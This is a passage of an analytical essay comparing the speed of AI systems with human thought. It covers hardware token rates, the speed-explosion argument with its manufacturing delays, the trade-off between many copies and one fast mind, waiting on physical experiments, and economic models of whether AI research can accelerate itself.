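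Hardware soon passed this figure. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, cites a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that wrote 1,500 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, 30 times Erdil's estimate. OpenAI now advertises up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cerebras claims more than 4,400 for a smaller open model. Erdil was thus estimating how fast GPUs could run efficiently. By his own data, 200 multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second if the owner accepts mostly idle hardware.

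His main objection still holds. A chip running at a billion cycles per second and generating 4,400 tokens per second uses more than 200,000 cycles for each token.

One participant in the online discussion of Erdil's post replied that a neuron's firing rate isn't a rate of useful thought either. A person reacts to a simple signal in about 200 milliseconds, enough time for only about 40 successive firings at 200 per second. Brains and chips seem to need very different numbers of basic steps to do something useful, so the ratio of their rates is still a poor guide to which thinks faster.

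Another participant, an AI chip engineer, proposed building a separate multiplying unit for each of a model's 175 billion weights. Each layer would then take about ten clock cycles, and the engineer estimated that the system could run about a million times as fast as the brain. It would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100. Erdil called the idea speculative and pointed out that signals take time to cross so much silicon. At ten cycles per layer and a billion cycles per second, a 100-layer model would generate a million tokens per second. The fastest speed Cerebras claims is less than half a percent of that.

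Gwern argues that current systems are far from any physical limit on speed. He lists ways to reduce latency, including programming languages designed for models, shorter chains of thought, smaller models and chips with the model's weights built in. He guesses that together these could cut the time for one programming task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. Nobody has tested the combination, and some of the changes could make the programs worse. Advertised speeds have roughly tripled since his example, though for a different model.

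He also explains why a modest lead in speed can be enough to win some contests. In high-frequency trading, the fastest trader may win most of the trades. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors because it sees the opponent's move in time to respond.

Erdil prefers to compare total operations. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the same as an H100, and concludes that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. Other participants objected that a more efficient program might produce the same thoughts with far fewer operations. Total operations also measure throughput rather than latency.

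Several participants preferred to compare how long people and AI systems take on tasks that both can complete, and one estimated that language models were 10 to 100 times as fast as people on such tasks. This is the most useful of the proposed measures, although it covers only tasks that AI systems can already do.

### The speed explosion

A fast digital mind might also design faster hardware for itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. The argument needs five premises:

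| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI systems can do all the work of designing new processors | Assumed |
| Every doubling of processor speed takes two years of work, as the designers experience time | Extrapolated from past progress by human designers |
| The AI designers move to each new processor and work twice as fast on it | Assumed |
| Nothing else in the cycle takes a fixed amount of time | Assumed, and false for current chip production |
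| The doublings can continue forever | Assumed, although known physics rules it out |

The conclusion is that the designers' speed exceeds every finite value within four years. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The time for n generations is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years

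This never reaches four years, however large n becomes.

Now suppose that factories need half a year to produce each new generation of processors, however fast the designers think. According to a participant in the discussion of Erdil's post, chip production currently takes months. The total time becomes

4 × (1 − 1/2^n) + n/2 years

| Generations | Speed relative to the start | Years without delay | Years with half-year delay |
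|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.0 | 14.0 |

The term n/2 grows without limit, so speed no longer becomes infinite by a finite date. But progress remains very fast. The first doubling takes two and a half years, and once design time is negligible, each doubling takes six months.

The finite limit would return if manufacturing also kept getting faster. If each delay were 10% shorter than the last, the delays would total five years, and speed would become infinite after nine years. A fixed minimum delay, however short, would prevent this.

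Design work may also get harder. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last and the designers work twice as fast as before, design time shrinks by only a quarter per generation. Without manufacturing delays, the limit then comes after eight years. If each doubling takes twice as much work, the gain in speed only offsets the extra work, and every generation takes two years.

The philosopher David Thorstad considers such obstacles likely. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* includes the objections that the remaining ideas are harder, essential components can become bottlenecks, and resources are limited. Another summary gives examples from chipmaking. Circuits need much more energy than they used to, factories have become far more expensive, and the smallest transistors are about ten atoms across.

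Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but argues that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a speed explosion could go far beyond human capacity before it ended. He also notes that Yudkowsky's article is labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky does not endorse its argument from hardware trends in his later work.

### One fast mind or many copies

Extra hardware can also run more copies of a mind. A thousand copies at human speed do as much thinking per day as one mind at a thousand times human speed. The fast mind can do the copies' tasks one after another and finish when they do. But when each step of a problem depends on the one before, the copies can't divide the work, so they need a thousand days to solve what the fast mind solves in one.

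Faster systems usually need more hardware to do the same work, however, because they leave more of their arithmetic capacity idle. A participant in the discussion of Erdil's post illustrated this with assumed figures. Two million GPUs might run about 46,500 minds at human speed, or 74 minds at 125 times human speed. The 74 fast minds would do as much work as about 9,300 people, a fifth of the larger group's output.

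Copies also have advantages over human workers. Sotala points out that a person needs two or three decades to become productive, while a digital mind can be copied as soon as hardware is available. A copy that never rests can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. Current AI systems already have both advantages.

Sotala also suggests that copies with identical goals could cooperate perfectly, but this remains an assumption. The copies of Claude that ported Bun all worked towards the same goal and still interfered with each other's changes.

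In research, the value of more copies depends on whether they have different ideas. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams making the same discovery contribute hardly more than one team would, whereas two factories produce twice as many goods as one. Economists often model this by making the rate of progress proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power below 1. If the power is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast.

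Trammell thinks even this formula is too optimistic, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. In his model, effective research effort is therefore limited to the smaller of the researchers and equipment available and the amount that current tools can divide, coordinate and combine. One such tool is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project.

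The course of progress after AI takes over research therefore depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, they do not hold back an explosion. Somewhat slower improvement delays it, and still slower improvement can leave progress growing exponentially at a higher but steady rate. Trammell says that there has been very little study of which outcome is likely. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring at what group size extra agents stop helping.

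Another problem is that copies of a current model have strongly correlated biases, so many of them may overlook the same idea. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, since neural networks are easier to alter than brains. He also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share every result.

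Companies and universities can already do more work in parallel by adding people. Sotala observes that this does not speed up sequential work, and that organisations tend to become less efficient as they grow. He cites James Bach's argument that organisations are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so advanced AI would strengthen them without changing what kind of thing they are.

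This argument is fairly convincing for copies that think at human speed, since a thousand of them would resemble a large and unusually well-coordinated laboratory. It is less convincing for a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast, because no organisation today can hire such a mind.

Large human projects also show when parallel work saves time. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers whether a project the size of the Manhattan Project could produce human-level AI, notes that money speeds up research most when teams can try several approaches at once and test them quickly. Money helps less when researchers must solve one problem before starting the next, or when each test takes a long time. Copies of a digital mind would face the same limits.

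### Waiting for the physical world

Even a very fast mind may have to wait for its experiments. A participant in the discussion of Erdil's post imagines an AI system that does ten years of engine design in a day. Factories then need a month to build a thousand candidate engines in parallel, and accelerated wear tests take another month. If a reliable engine takes ten such rounds, the AI system needs a little over 20 months.

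People who spent ten years on each design and the same two months on building and testing would need almost 102 years. The AI system therefore finishes about 60 times as fast (the participant says 50), although it thinks more than 3,600 times as fast. Thinking even faster would save at most ten days.

Another participant replied that a much faster thinker would not need the same experiments, because it could write better simulators, choose each measurement more carefully, and work on things that are quick to test, such as modified cells. If it needed only three rounds for the engine, it would finish in about six months, 200 times as fast as people who needed ten rounds.

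This is the best answer to the physical objection, but it assumes that long thought and a few observations can produce an accurate simulator. The first participant doubted this because published laboratory data are often incomplete or inconsistent. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to settle the point.

The physical objection is also compatible with a very large speed advantage. In the example, even the system that needs all ten rounds does a century of engineering in less than two years.

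### Can AI research speed itself up?

Many experiments in AI research run on computers, so they can avoid the slow steps of manufacturing, but they still need compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computers. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and that research produces still better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

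Capability in this calculation is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Link | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From research effort to better algorithms | 1 | Both are estimated to triple every year, with incomplete data on effort |
| From better algorithms to capability | 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement | Measured for training compute and assumed to be the same for algorithms |
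| From capability to research effort | Unknown | Almost no direct evidence |

The unknown link must therefore be stronger than 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain would have to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

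Self-reported gains are probably too high, and engineers' productivity does not account for compute, which is also part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on how quickly algorithms become more efficient, which is uncertain. They assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold increase. If the tenfold estimate is used and nothing else changes, the first link has a strength of 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% gain. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold rises instead. That is also possible, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

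The need for compute could weaken the loop, because a faster AI researcher would still have to wait for experiments to run. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. It is unclear how far more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

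New algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. There is evidence that past algorithmic progress mainly helped large models. This may be because developers looked for algorithms that suited their growing supply of compute, in which case they might find different ones if that supply stopped growing.

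The strongest reply to the compute objection is that the supply of compute need not stay fixed. More capable AI systems can earn more money, which companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model but expect it to work more slowly, and they have not yet estimated its strength. Local opposition, which contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, could slow the loop further.

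In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) is more optimistic about an acceleration on fixed hardware. In his model, this acceleration requires AI systems to take over more research tasks and to do more work per unit of compute. If they only become more efficient, the tasks left to people hold up progress, and taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same compute more thinly.

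Each kind of progress needs a return above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend well below 1. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of his simulations. The model accounts for duplicated research but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so its results do not rebut the objection that these shortages would hold progress back.
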